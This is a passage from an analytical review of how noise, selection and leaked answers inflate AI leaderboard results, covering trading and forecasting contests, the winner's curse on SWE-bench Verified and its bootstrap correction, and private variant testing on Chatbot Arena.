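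Wang ran six models 91 times through three periods of the American market: a rally, a slow decline, and a crash with its recovery. No run had a statistically significant alpha, and exposure to the market and to styles accounted for 78% of the return in the typical run. The models' choices were about as good as picking a random company from the same sector on the same day. The standard error of a single run's alpha was about 7% a year, so a run would have needed an alpha of about 14% to be statistically significant. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models in the 2026 rally were 8.7 points apart.

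Simulations on past prices allow longer tests and repeated runs, which live contests do not, but the models may have memorized what happened. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved during 2022 without giving it any data, and its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with their actual movements. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25. To reduce the effect of memory, Zhu and colleagues hid company names and dates. When they asked ten models to identify both the share and the date from the disguised data, none succeeded more than 1.5% of the time.

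### Scoring forecasts instead of profits

Organisers can also test a model's judgement about the future without letting it choose how much to stake. *Foresight Arena* (2026) compares AI agents with prediction markets, where the price of a bet serves as a probability. An agent's score on each question is the market's Brier score minus its own. If the market says b, the agent says p and the true probability is q, the standard error of the agent's average advantage over n independent questions is about

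2 × |b − p| × √(q(1 − q)) / √n

Suppose the market puts the probability at 50% on each question, the agent puts it at 60%, and 60% is correct. After 400 questions, the agent's lead is about two standard errors, as in MacKay's example of an error of 0.1. A trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs four years to reach the same certainty, and one with a ratio of 2 needs a year. Many questions can be open at once, so 400 may take only a few months to resolve. A trader can also hold many positions at once, but they often move together, as Claude's three coins did.

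An agent can still raise its variance by moving further from the market, which increases the standard error. But every question counts equally, and nobody can borrow. The field is also small, with about 20 independent entrants. With 1,000 questions, the formula used for Kaggle's contest implies that the most likely winner has an error between 0.02 and 0.03, compared with 0.10 in Aldous's tournament. The leader of such a ranking is therefore likely to be one of the better forecasters.

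Results become noisy again when forecasts are turned back into bets. Prophet Arena, a forecasting benchmark described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), also calculates what 23 models would have earned by betting on their own forecasts. The average returns have wide confidence intervals because most events pay little or nothing and a few pay a great deal. Sharpe ratios, measured here per event instead of per year, don't separate the leaders either. OpenAI's o3 came first with −0.013, so even the best model did worse than not betting, and GPT-5 came second with −0.021. Establishing that gap at two standard errors would take about 120,000 events if the two models' returns were independent.

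## SWE-bench Verified and the inflation of published top scores

Unlike traders and forecasters, entrants in a coding benchmark have almost no choice over how much variance to take on when each task is graded pass or fail and the score is the percentage passed. SWE-bench Verified is the best-known benchmark of this kind, and its leaderboard shows how far a top score overstates quality when a fixed set of entrants takes a fixed test once and none of them deliberately takes on extra variance.

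Each task comes from a problem that developers reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A system receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that it passes a set of hidden tests. Some tests check the fix, and others check that nothing else has broken. In 2024 software engineers working with OpenAI reviewed 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. According to SWE-bench, the leaderboard ranks whole systems, so one language model can appear many times with different software around it.

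Xu and colleagues analysed the leaderboard of 27 February 2026, which had 173 entries. Two entries tied for first place at 79.2%, or 396 of 500 tasks, and both used Claude 4.5 Opus. For an entrant with a true success rate of 79%, the standard error on 500 tasks is about 1.8 points. Other entries near the top have a similar standard error, so erratic entrants gain no advantage here. It is unclear how much of the 79.2% is due to luck.

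### Bias at every rank

Sorting a list of noisy scores distorts all of it. Xu and colleagues call the distortion rank-induced bias and define it for each rank k:

bias at rank k = expected value of (observed score − quality) for whichever entrant lands at rank k

The top score in a ranking tends to overstate its entrant's quality, an effect called the winner's curse. Among three equally good and equally noisy entrants, the top score is on average too high by as much as the bottom score is too low, and the middle score is about right. The bias comes from selecting scores by rank, since each entrant's score is unbiased before the list is sorted.

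This pattern repeats down a long leaderboard. If the leaderboard has several groups of equally good entrants, with clear gaps between the groups, the highest score in each group is too high and the lowest is too low. The top entrant in the second group may therefore have a more inflated score than the last entrant in the first group.

### Resampling fewer tasks than the test has

Nobody knows the entrants' true qualities, so Xu and colleagues use a bootstrap to estimate the bias from the table of results. The method treats the 500 tasks as if they were all the tasks that exist, which makes every entrant's "quality" known exactly, and then draws new tests from those tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, it has four steps.

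1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, with replacement, so that some tasks appear more than once. Keep all 173 results for each drawn task together, since entrants tend to find the same tasks hard.
2. Score and rank the 173 entrants on the drawn tasks.
3. At each rank, take the entrant's score on the draw and subtract its score on all 500 tasks.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences at each rank and multiply by √(268/500), or 0.73.

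The multiplication is necessary because a test of 268 tasks is noisier than one of 500, so it inflates the top score more. At rank 1 the result is 1.12 points, down from about 1.5 points, the average amount by which a draw's leader scored higher on that draw than on the full set.

An ordinary bootstrap, which would draw 500 tasks instead of 268, underestimates the inflation when entrants are tied in quality. Suppose two entrants are equally good, and one finishes two points ahead by luck. The bootstrap treats that gap as a real difference in every draw, so the leader wins most draws without needing much luck. For two tied entrants with independent, normally distributed noise, the bootstrap estimate averages only 71% of the true inflation. A larger benchmark does not fix this, because the lucky gap and the noise shrink at the same rate.

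Drawing fewer tasks makes the noise in each draw large compared with the lucky gap. If the method draws m tasks out of N, the share of the inflation that it finds in this two-entrant case is

1/√(1 + m/N)

The correction removes 81% of the inflation when it draws 268 of the 500 tasks, and this share approaches 100% as the draws get smaller. That agrees with a simulation by Xu and colleagues, in which two models had true success rates of 50% and 50.5%. The worse model won 43% of the time, and the winner's score was 1.23 points too high on average. The correction reduced that error to 0.22 points, or to 0.05 points with draws of only 41 tasks.

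Very small draws subtract too much when one entrant really is better than the other. In a second simulation, the success rates were 50% and 60%, and the winner's true inflation was below 0.01 points. Draws of 268 tasks wrongly subtracted 0.18 points, and draws of 41 tasks subtracted 0.82. Xu and colleagues chose a draw size of m = N^0.9, where N is the number of tasks in the benchmark, before looking at any leaderboard. The technique is called the m-out-of-N bootstrap.

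### The leaders after the correction

Two entries share first place, so Xu and colleagues average the corrections for ranks 1 and 2 and subtract the result, 0.90 points, from each score. This lowers 79.2% to 78.3%. The estimated inflation for a sole leader is larger, at the 1.12 points given above.

A reduction of 0.9 points, or four and a half tasks, is larger than many of the gains that set new records. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025. The median rise was 0.8 points, and 7 of the 13 were smaller than 0.9. This comparison is only a rough guide, since each earlier record was inflated too and earlier leaderboards had fewer entries. A more direct test compares the gap between the new and old record holders with its standard error. If the two get different results on 15% of the 500 tasks, the standard error of the gap is √(0.15/500), or 1.7 points. A rise of 0.8 points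 is then less than half a standard error.

The same 5,000 draws also show how secure each rank is. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of draws, and the third-place entry, which scored 78.8%, came first in 26.4%. The middle 80% of ranks ran from 1st to 6th for both leaders and from 5th to 21st for the two entries tied at 9th.

Xu and colleagues then group the entries into tiers. They go down the leaderboard, adding each entry to the current tier if all the intervals in the tier would still have at least one rank in common, and starting a new tier if not. This produces 15 tiers. The first contains 13 entries, all of which could plausibly be 6th. Xu and colleagues call the package of corrected scores, rank probabilities, intervals and tiers RULER (Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report), and want leaderboards to publish it next to the raw ranking.

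The first tier has 13 entries with 80% intervals, 15 with 90%, 24 with 95% and 29 with 99%. The intervals also come from a 268-task test, so they are wider than they would be with a fresh set of 500 tasks.

### Fourteen benchmarks

Xu and colleagues applied RULER to 14 benchmarks. It lowered the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 points, and by more than one point on seven of the benchmarks. On 12 of the 14, the leading tier contained more than one model. The table shows nine of these benchmarks.

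| Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Reduction, in points | Entries in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench Instruction Following | following instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.9 | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline | customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.1 | 5 |
| Tau2 Retail | customer service | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 2.2 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | coding | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 1.5 | 9 |
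| SWE-bench Verified | coding | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.9 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Pro | coding | 395 | 14 | 44.3% | 0.9 | 4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | answers to instructions | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 0.5 | 3 |
| Tau2 Telecom | customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.2% | 0.2 | 1 |
| WildBench | answers to real users' requests | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.1 | 2 |

The number of tasks affects the reduction more than the number of entries does. The reduction is half a point for AlpacaEval 2, which has 208 entries, and three points for Tau2 Airline, which has seven. WildBench has the most tasks, and it uses marks from 1 to 10, which usually vary less from task to task than passes and fails do.

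The reduction also depends on how far apart the leaders are. Tau2 Retail and Tau2 Telecom have the same number of tasks and entries, but the reduction is more than ten times as large on Retail. The Telecom leader came first in 94% of draws, so luck played little part in its win.

### Rescoring on the other half

The best evidence for the correction comes from a split-sample test by Xu and colleagues, in which the top score on the first half of the tasks was 2.38 points too high on average. When they calculated the correction from the first half alone and checked it against the second, the average error at rank 1 fell by about 70%, to 0.73 points. At ranks 2 to 5 it fell by roughly half. On SWE-bench Verified, the error at rank 1 fell from 1.96 points to 0.18.

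The correction worked less well on some benchmarks than the averages suggest. On LiveBench's 50 instruction-following tasks, it reduced the error only from 7.83 points to 3.22. It increased the error at rank 1 on two benchmarks, Tau2 Telecom and a pooled version of LiveBench. Both have a clear leader whose score was barely inflated, so the correction subtracted too much, as it did in the simulation with a 10-point gap.

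Scores on half a benchmark are also noisy, so Xu and colleagues simulated 100 leaderboards in which they knew every entrant's quality. They fitted these to the SWE-bench Verified results, giving each of the 173 entries an ability and each task a difficulty. The winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. The table compares four ways of correcting it. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

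| Correction | Average error left in the winner's score, in points | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.41 | 1.97 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | +0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | +0.46 | 1.62 |
| Shrinkage | +1.10 | 1.75 |
| Repeated half-splits, rescaled to the full test | +0.06 | 1.64 |

Shrinkage, the standard remedy in the baseball example, did badly here, probably because the 173 entries range so widely in strength that the formula hardly changes any score. The leaders are close to one another and far from the group average, so pulling them towards that average does not correct for the luck that put one of them on top.

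All four methods remove the average inflation but not the luck in any particular winner's score. The last column shows that the typical error is still about 1.5 points, larger than most of the record gains of 2025.

### How many tasks would be enough

Because inflation falls only with the square root of the number of tasks, a test long enough to cut it from 0.9 points to 0.2 would need

500 × (0.9/0.2)² ≈ 10,000 tasks

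Xu and colleagues start from the larger figure of 1.12 points for a sole leader and calculate that about 10,000 tasks would reduce it to 0.25. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 63,000. Both figures assume that the field and the kind of task stay the same. Better scoring cannot fully make up for having too few tasks. *The Ladder* (2015) proves that with k entrants and n tasks, no method of reporting scores can guarantee a worst-case error smaller than some constant times √(log k / n), even when the entrants are fixed in advance.

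Producing 10,000 good coding tasks would be expensive. The original SWE-bench has 2,294. SWE-bench Verified includes 29% of the problems reviewed for it, so at the same rate 10,000 tasks would take about 34,000 candidates and 100,000 individual reviews. RULER requires no new model runs, only the existing results for every entrant on every task.

Some organisers already publish this kind of information. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) reports a contest to detect false statements made by models that read images. Its leaderboard gives a 95% interval for each team's rank and the probability that each team would outrank the next one down. For the top English systems, these probabilities ranged from 0.32 to 0.45, so the order of adjacent teams was no more reliable than a coin toss.

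### Which models could be the best

A buyer may care less about the inflated score than about whether the top-ranked model is the best one. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines this using data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks publicly downloadable models. When its simulations redrew the prompts, the reported winner was truly the best model between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

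Publishing a 95% confidence interval for each model's score does not solve this, because picking a winner involves many comparisons at once. If 172 rivals were all as good as a given model, testing each at the 5% level would produce about nine false findings that a rival is better. *The Leaderboard Lottery* therefore uses multiple comparisons with the best, a method that returns a set of models with at least a 95% probability of containing the truly best one.

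A common way to build such a set is to compare every pair of models on the same prompts and divide the average difference by its standard error. The threshold for excluding a model must allow for the number of pairs. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) describes how to set it with a bootstrap, which resamples the prompts many times and each time records the largest standardised difference that chance produces among all the pairs. The threshold is the 95th percentile of these maximum differences. A model is excluded if any rival's standardised lead over it exceeds the threshold.

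If the threshold is three standard errors and the standard error of a gap is 1.7 points, as in the example of two record holders, every SWE-bench Verified entry scoring above about 74% would stay in the set. In *The Leaderboard Lottery*, the sets contained between 8 and 35 models. These sets are larger than most of RULER's leading tiers, partly because they come with a guarantee, while RULER's intervals summarize the draws without guaranteeing any particular coverage for all entries together. The method in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) gave smaller sets than a standard correction on all but one of the problems tested.

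Statistical tests that compare two models directly also leave small gaps unresolved. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared five small open models on four benchmarks, which gave 40 pairs. In seven of those pairs, the two models scored within two points of each other. Four statistical tests all showed no significant difference for six of the seven, and gave conflicting results for the other.

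The 0–58% figure matters less to someone who only wants a good model, because the reported winner is most often not the best one when many models are almost equally good. A buyer can choose the cheapest or fastest of those models. The figure is a bigger problem for claims that a new model is the best in the world.

### Do the assumptions hold?

RULER's theory assumes that tasks are independent draws from one large population. But the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified come from 12 projects, and a system that handles one project's code well may pass many of that project's tasks. Other benchmarks have a similar structure. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* found that model rankings vary substantially between the subjects of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

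Xu and colleagues tried two alternatives on SWE-bench Verified. Keeping the mix of projects fixed in each draw changed the reduction at rank 1 from 1.12 points to 1.20 and the leading tier from 13 entries to 12. Letting all the tasks of a project move up or down together made the reduction 1.16 points, but the leading tier fell to four entries, and the third-placed entry came first more often than either of the two leaders.

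The inflation estimate is therefore robust, but the number 13 is not. Part of the fall to four is probably technical, because the clustered version adds as much noise as a 500-task test has, while the standard version adds as much as a 268-task test has. Twelve projects are also too few to measure shared effects well. On Tau2 Telecom, which has only three types of task, grouping tasks by type raised the reduction from 0.18 points to 1.05.

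The proofs also assume that entrants fall into groups of exactly equal quality, with clear gaps between the groups. Real leaders are rarely exactly equal, and Xu and colleagues call the assumption an idealisation. They tested it in simulations with up to 100 models. When the models were close in quality but not equal, the choice of m hardly mattered, and any exponent between 0.4 and 0.9 gave a typical error within 8% of the lowest. When all the models were exactly tied, smaller draws were better, and with 100 models the standard setting gave a typical error about 50% above the lowest.

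On SWE-bench Verified, the estimated inflation of the top score rises from 1.12 points with draws of 268 tasks to 1.91 with draws of 12. On all 14 benchmarks, the standard setting gives the smallest estimate of any setting tried, and in the artificial leaderboards it underestimated inflation by about 0.2 points on average. For a sole leader, an inflation of 1.1 to 1.4 points is more likely than the headline figure of 0.9.

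RULER also treats each recorded result as fixed, although a system that solves a task half the time may pass on one run and fail on the next. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) resampled both problems and runs in a comparison of 16 models on coding problems. Only 3 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were distinguishable at the 95% level. Resampling only the problems separated 3 or 4 pairs, so accounting for variation between runs made little difference to that count. Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 86.7%, but it came first in only 57% of the resamples.

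Companies do not always base their announced scores on the same tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, each leaving out tasks that did not run reliably on its systems. Epoch AI uses 484 and expects the effect of its exclusions to be negligible. In principle, though, a system that passes 75% of 477 tasks could score anywhere from 71.6% to 76.2% on the full 500. A calculation based on submitted entries also cannot account for variants that developers tried but never submitted, or for repeated tuning on the same public tasks.

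### Flawed tasks, leaked answers and what replaced the benchmark

By the time of the snapshot, faulty tasks were a bigger reason than noise to distrust the top of this leaderboard. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. In 59.4% of these tasks, the tests or the problem description had serious faults. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for fixes to additional problems.

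That makes about 82 faulty tasks out of 500. If none of them were solvable, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%. Most of the apparent room for improvement would then be faulty tasks, with the leaders competing over the last few points.

Models could solve some of the faulty tasks because the answers were in their training data. The problems and their fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included the version of Django that introduced a parameter the task required but didn't mention. All the leading models that OpenAI tested, including Anthropic's and Google's, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks.

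None of the remedies for the winner's curse detects leaked answers. Leaks raise an entrant's expected score on any sample of tasks from the same public pool, so statistically they count as quality. Splitting the benchmark in half does not help because the answers to both halves have leaked, and adding ten thousand more tasks from public projects would have the same problem.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Ganhotra (2026) recounts in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI withdrew this advice in July 2026 after finding that about 30% of the tasks in Pro's public part were broken. The top score on that part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Ganhotra notes that developers still report scores on these benchmarks with footnotes about memorisation, and argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results and checks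 for leaks.

SWE-bench still publishes a leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified. Its default view now compares models running inside the same simple software, instead of comparing whole systems. But developers of new coding models increasingly use other tests. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), a launch announcement from November, compares eight models on five coding benchmarks, none of which is SWE-bench Verified.

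Newer benchmarks guard better against leaks but tend to be small. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) had practising engineers write 100 new tasks and kept 76 of them secret. Seven models attempted each task five times. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra second with 63.7%, and the gap was not statistically significant. Repeating the tasks reduces the noise between runs but not the luck of which tasks the engineers wrote. Other things being equal, that luck inflates the top score about 2.2 times as much as it would on a 500-task test.

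## Private model variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by its visitors' votes. It lets developers test unreleased versions in private and then release the one they like best. The site opened in 2023 and later changed its name to LMArena, then to Arena. By May 2025 it had collected over 3 million votes on more than 400 models, according to LMArena (2025).

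### From votes to ratings

A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them or for a tie. A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena therefore fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a rating and assumes that only the difference between two ratings matters:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

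A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 55 of 100 against C. A's odds of beating B are 60 to 40, or 1.5, which corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(1.5) = 70 points. By the same formula, B leads C by 35 points. A is therefore 105 points ahead of C and should win about 65% of votes against C, even if the two have never met. If they have met, the three results rarely fit one set of ratings exactly, so the Arena picks the ratings that make all the votes most probable.

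If a model meets opponents of similar strength whose ratings are already known, the standard error of its own rating after n votes is about 347/√n points. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and still 6.3 after 3,000. The average gap between neighbouring models at the top is smaller, at about 3 points. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first-ranked model beat the 20th only 58% of the time in spring 2026, which is a lead of 56 points over 19 places.

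### Twenty-seven versions before Llama 4

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million votes and 243 models. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which submits its own models to the Arena. From January to March 2025, they sampled battles on the live site and asked the anonymous models which company had made them. They attributed 10 models to Google and 27 to Meta, which tested all of its models in March, shortly before it released Llama 4. They found another 16 Meta variants on the Arena's leaderboard for image questions, for a total of 43. The counts are estimates, since a model can be wrong about who made it.

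When a company tests 27 variants and publishes one, visitors to the leaderboard cannot see that it chose among them. If all 27 were equally good and each had 3,000 votes, the highest rating would on average be about 2.0 standard errors, or 13 points, too high. Near the top of the ranking, 13 points is a difference of about four places.

Another problem with the Llama 4 entry was that it differed from the version the public could download. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) quotes a statement in which the Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Arena then added the public version to the site as well.

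### How much the best of many variants gains

Singh and colleagues simulated votes for a family of variants with an average rating of 1,200 and recorded the highest resulting rating. With 20 variants, it was about 50 points above the baseline. The paper's summary of findings still lists a gain of about 100 points for ten variants.

*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the Arena, had criticized the original simulation for drawing ratings from a normal distribution and using no votes, so that the size of the gain depended entirely on the variance Singh and colleagues had chosen. In the Arena's own simulation, reported in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the best of 50 identical variants gained about 11 points after 3,000 votes each. The formula above gives a similar figure of 14 points. Singh and colleagues then rebuilt their simulation with generated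 votes and a fitted Bradley–Terry model, which produced the 50 points.

The two results can both be right because they measure different things. For the best of 20 variants to gain 50 points, the ratings need a standard deviation of about 27 points, but noise from 3,000 votes per variant produces a standard deviation of only 6. The remaining spread has to come from variants with far fewer votes or from real differences between the variants. Suppose 27 variants have true ratings with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each gets 3,000 votes. The best observed rating is then about 42 points above the average, of which 38 points are real and 4 are luck, so nearly all of the gain would remain if new votes were collected.

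The Arena does not consider the 38 points a bias, because it thinks a benchmark should also help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues object that this is unfair when only some companies test many variants. In the example above, a company whose variants average 1,200 would publish a model with a true rating of about 1,238 and overtake a rival whose variants average 1,220 but that submitted only one. The ranking would then partly measure how many variants each company tested.

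Willison notes that answers with bulleted lists or of a particular length tend to do better on the Arena, so a company that picks the best of 27 variants by votes may be picking the one whose style appeals most to these voters. New votes from the same kind of visitor cannot reveal this, just as splitting SWE-bench in half cannot reveal leaked answers.

Singh and colleagues also tested real submissions. In March 2025 they entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names, without telling the Arena. One copy got a rating of 1,069 and the other 1,052. LMArena correctly answered that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. Each rating has a standard error of about 11 points, so two identical models would differ by 12 points on average. In this test, that noise was enough to put four other models between the two copies.

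They then entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had been candidates for release. The two versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so at least part of it is probably real. A company with only two variants could gain several places by publishing the higher-scoring one.

### Unequal access to votes and data

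Private testing also gives a company data, because it sees the requests visitors send to its models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google's received 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and another 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in 34% of all battles, whereas no model from the smaller company Reka exceeded 3.3%.

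LMArena replied that open models had received 40.9% of the votes, and that an earlier figure of 8.8% had left out open-weight models such as Llama. The revised paper counts open-weight models separately from other open models, and the two shares add up to 38.6%, so little of that disagreement remains. On the sampling rates, LMArena said it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and that the biggest companies often have several of them.

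To estimate how much Arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the Arena. They had a language model compare each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena visitors. They also tested general knowledge with MMLU.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
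|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge did not improve. One reason may be that visitors repeat requests. In January 2025, 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word.

LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human votes and provides little evidence about the live site. Singh and colleagues answer that ArenaHard rankings correlate at 98.6% with those from human votes. However, that correlation is for models that developers had not tuned on Arena requests, and such tuning could raise a model's score with ArenaHard's judge more than with people. The experiment also provides little evidence about how much a large company would gain, since it probably has plenty of similar data from its own chat service.

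The two sides disagree about whether the rules were fair. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an undisclosed policy that benefited a few preferred companies, and found no academic laboratory that used it. LMArena says it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. But it promised to state explicitly that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that its earlier policy had not made this clear.

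Singh and colleagues also complained that the Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though its public list of retired models had only 47 names. Dropping models can distort ratings because the Bradley–Terry model assumes that every vote comes from the same kind of contest. In a simulation with four models, they gradually shifted the requests from one type of task to another and found that removing one model halfway through changed the final order of all four. Since June 2025, the Arena has kept a public list of the models it retires.

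### The policy on private testing now

Under LMArena's May 2025 policy, all developers could test several variants before release. If a developer tested more than ten in parallel, the published rating would count as "provisional" until the model received 2,000 new votes.

The current rule covers more cases but doesn't specify how many votes are needed. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026) marks the rating of any model that went through anonymous testing as preliminary until the model has "enough fresh votes". The newest version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps this rule. Developers still receive the results privately and can withdraw a variant. They can test as many variants as the system can handle. At least 20% of battles must be between public models, so up to 80% may include a private variant.

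Singh and colleagues had asked the Arena to set a strict limit on variants, such as three at a time, and to publish every score permanently. The Arena has adopted neither proposal, but it has made it harder to publish a rating for one model and release another. Developers who want a rating before the official release must now confirm in writing that the rated and released models are identical, and the Arena removes the entry if they differ.

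Collecting new votes is a form of held-out rescoring, but it works less well if the Arena keeps the old votes. Suppose 27 equally good variants had 3,000 votes each, which inflates the best rating by 13 points. If the Arena adds 2,000 new votes to the old ones, the old votes make up three fifths of the total and the inflation falls only to about 8 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 16,000 new votes. Discarding the old votes would remove the inflation at once, but a rating from 2,000 votes has a standard error of 8 points.

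### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Leaderboard readers usually don't know how many variants a company tested, so they don't know how large a correction to make. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, instead calculate how many hidden variants a company could have tested before its published lead stopped being statistically significant.

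A company might score k variants on the same fixed test, publish the best one and finish ahead of a particular rival. Luck shared by all the models cancels out in the comparison. Some of the remaining luck is shared by the company's variants, which often start from the same base model and fail on the same questions. The rest is particular to each variant, and only this part gives the company more chances to be lucky.

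Yang and Chen then ask how large a lead luck alone could produce if none of the variants were better than the rival. The worst case is that all of them are exactly as good. If ρ is the correlation between the variants' scores and the scores are in units of their standard error, the chance that the published lead exceeds m is

the average over G of 1 − Φ((m − G)/√(1 − ρ))^k

where G is the luck that all k leads have in common and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Once G is fixed, the variants' remaining luck is independent, so the kth power is the chance that all k leads stay below m. The formula averages this over all possible values of G.

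The table shows the result for 27 variants, tested at the 5% level, assuming each variant's score has a correlation of 0.5 with the rival's. The second column comes from the model, and the other figures come from Yang and Chen.

| Correlation between variants | Average lead from luck alone, in standard errors | Lead needed for significance, in standard errors | Independent variants that would need the same lead |
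|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 1.5 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 1.3 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.71 | 1.1 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 0.7 | 2.31 | 4.8 |

A company that tested only one model would need a lead of 1.64 standard errors, and one that tested 27 independent variants would need 2.90. The more alike the variants are, the less the company gains from choosing among them. If the variants were identical and made the same mistakes on a fixed test, choosing the best of 27 would be the same as testing one.

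The sensitivity curve reverses this calculation by giving, for each possible correlation, the largest number of hidden variants with which a lead would still be significant. Yang and Chen apply it to 395 models from the original version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the first-placed model was 2.61 standard errors ahead of its rival. This lead remains significant with up to 13 hidden variants if they correlate at 0.42, 17 at 0.56, 30 at 0.71 and 165 at 0.86. If the company tested 27, the lead is significant only if the variants correlate at 0.69 or more.

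That threshold is calculated as if the standard error and the correlation with the rival were known. Both are estimated from the winner's own results, and selection can make them look better too. Allowing for this raises the threshold from 0.69 to 0.85 and cuts the numbers of variants to 7, 8, 11 and 30.

### Which correlation matters

Model variants' answers to individual questions can be much more strongly correlated than their leaderboard scores. Yang and Chen trained five variants of one small model, whose answers to individual questions correlated at about 0.90 across two benchmarks, MMLU and the mathematics test GSM8K. Their combined scores correlated at only 0.46. The leaderboard gives each benchmark equal weight, so GSM8K, which has 1,319 questions to MMLU's 14,042, accounted for 91% of the noise in the combined score, and the variants correlated at only 0.40 on GSM8K.

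This result depends on treating the questions as independent draws. If MMLU could have covered other subjects, each subject's questions should be treated as a group, and the correlation of the combined scores rises to 0.92. The best of 27 variants gains nearly three times as much from luck at a correlation of 0.46 as at 0.92. Outsiders cannot tell which correlation applies to a company's private variants, so Yang and Chen publish a curve instead of a single answer.

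The method also assumes that the company fixed its list of variants before it saw any results. The guarantee does not hold if the company uses the scores to design its next variants.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard audit

Yang and Chen ranked 395 models on 28,659 questions from six benchmarks and tested whether each model was significantly better than the one just below it. In 391 of the 394 pairs, the lead was too small to be significant even if the company had tested only one model. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

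Neighbouring models on the leaderboard are the hardest to tell apart. Ordinary noise already makes most claims that one is better than the other unreliable, so hidden variants are a secondary problem for those claims. Models far apart on the list can still differ clearly, so the ranking as a whole is not meaningless.

Only three leads were large enough for the number of hidden variants to matter. If 27 variants correlate at 0.56, the first-placed model's lead is no longer significant, and the third-placed model's lead loses significance with as few as three variants. The second-placed model's lead of 3.26 standard errors passes a stricter test that makes no assumption about correlation. In the later version of the leaderboard, the fourth-placed model's lead of 3.01 standard errors passes every test.

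The figure of 27 comes from the Arena. Nobody knows how many variants the companies on this leaderboard tested, but its public records show 10,019 submissions from 1,663 organisations. About two thirds of them submitted at least two models, and 3.2% submitted 27 or more.

The reduction for similar variants mostly disappears on the Arena because each variant gets its own votes. Even two identical models have nearly independent random errors in their ratings. Yang and Chen fitted ratings to 135,632 public battles and found correlations between −0.05 and −0.02 for pairs of models from the same company. The first-placed model led the second by 2.47 standard errors, which is significant for a single test but less than the roughly 2.7 needed to account for 27 hidden variants. Another lead near the top, of 3.9 standard errors, exceeded that threshold. Meta's experimental Llama 4 entry was in the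 top ten with a lead of only 1.0 standard errors.

### Fifty models within 50 points

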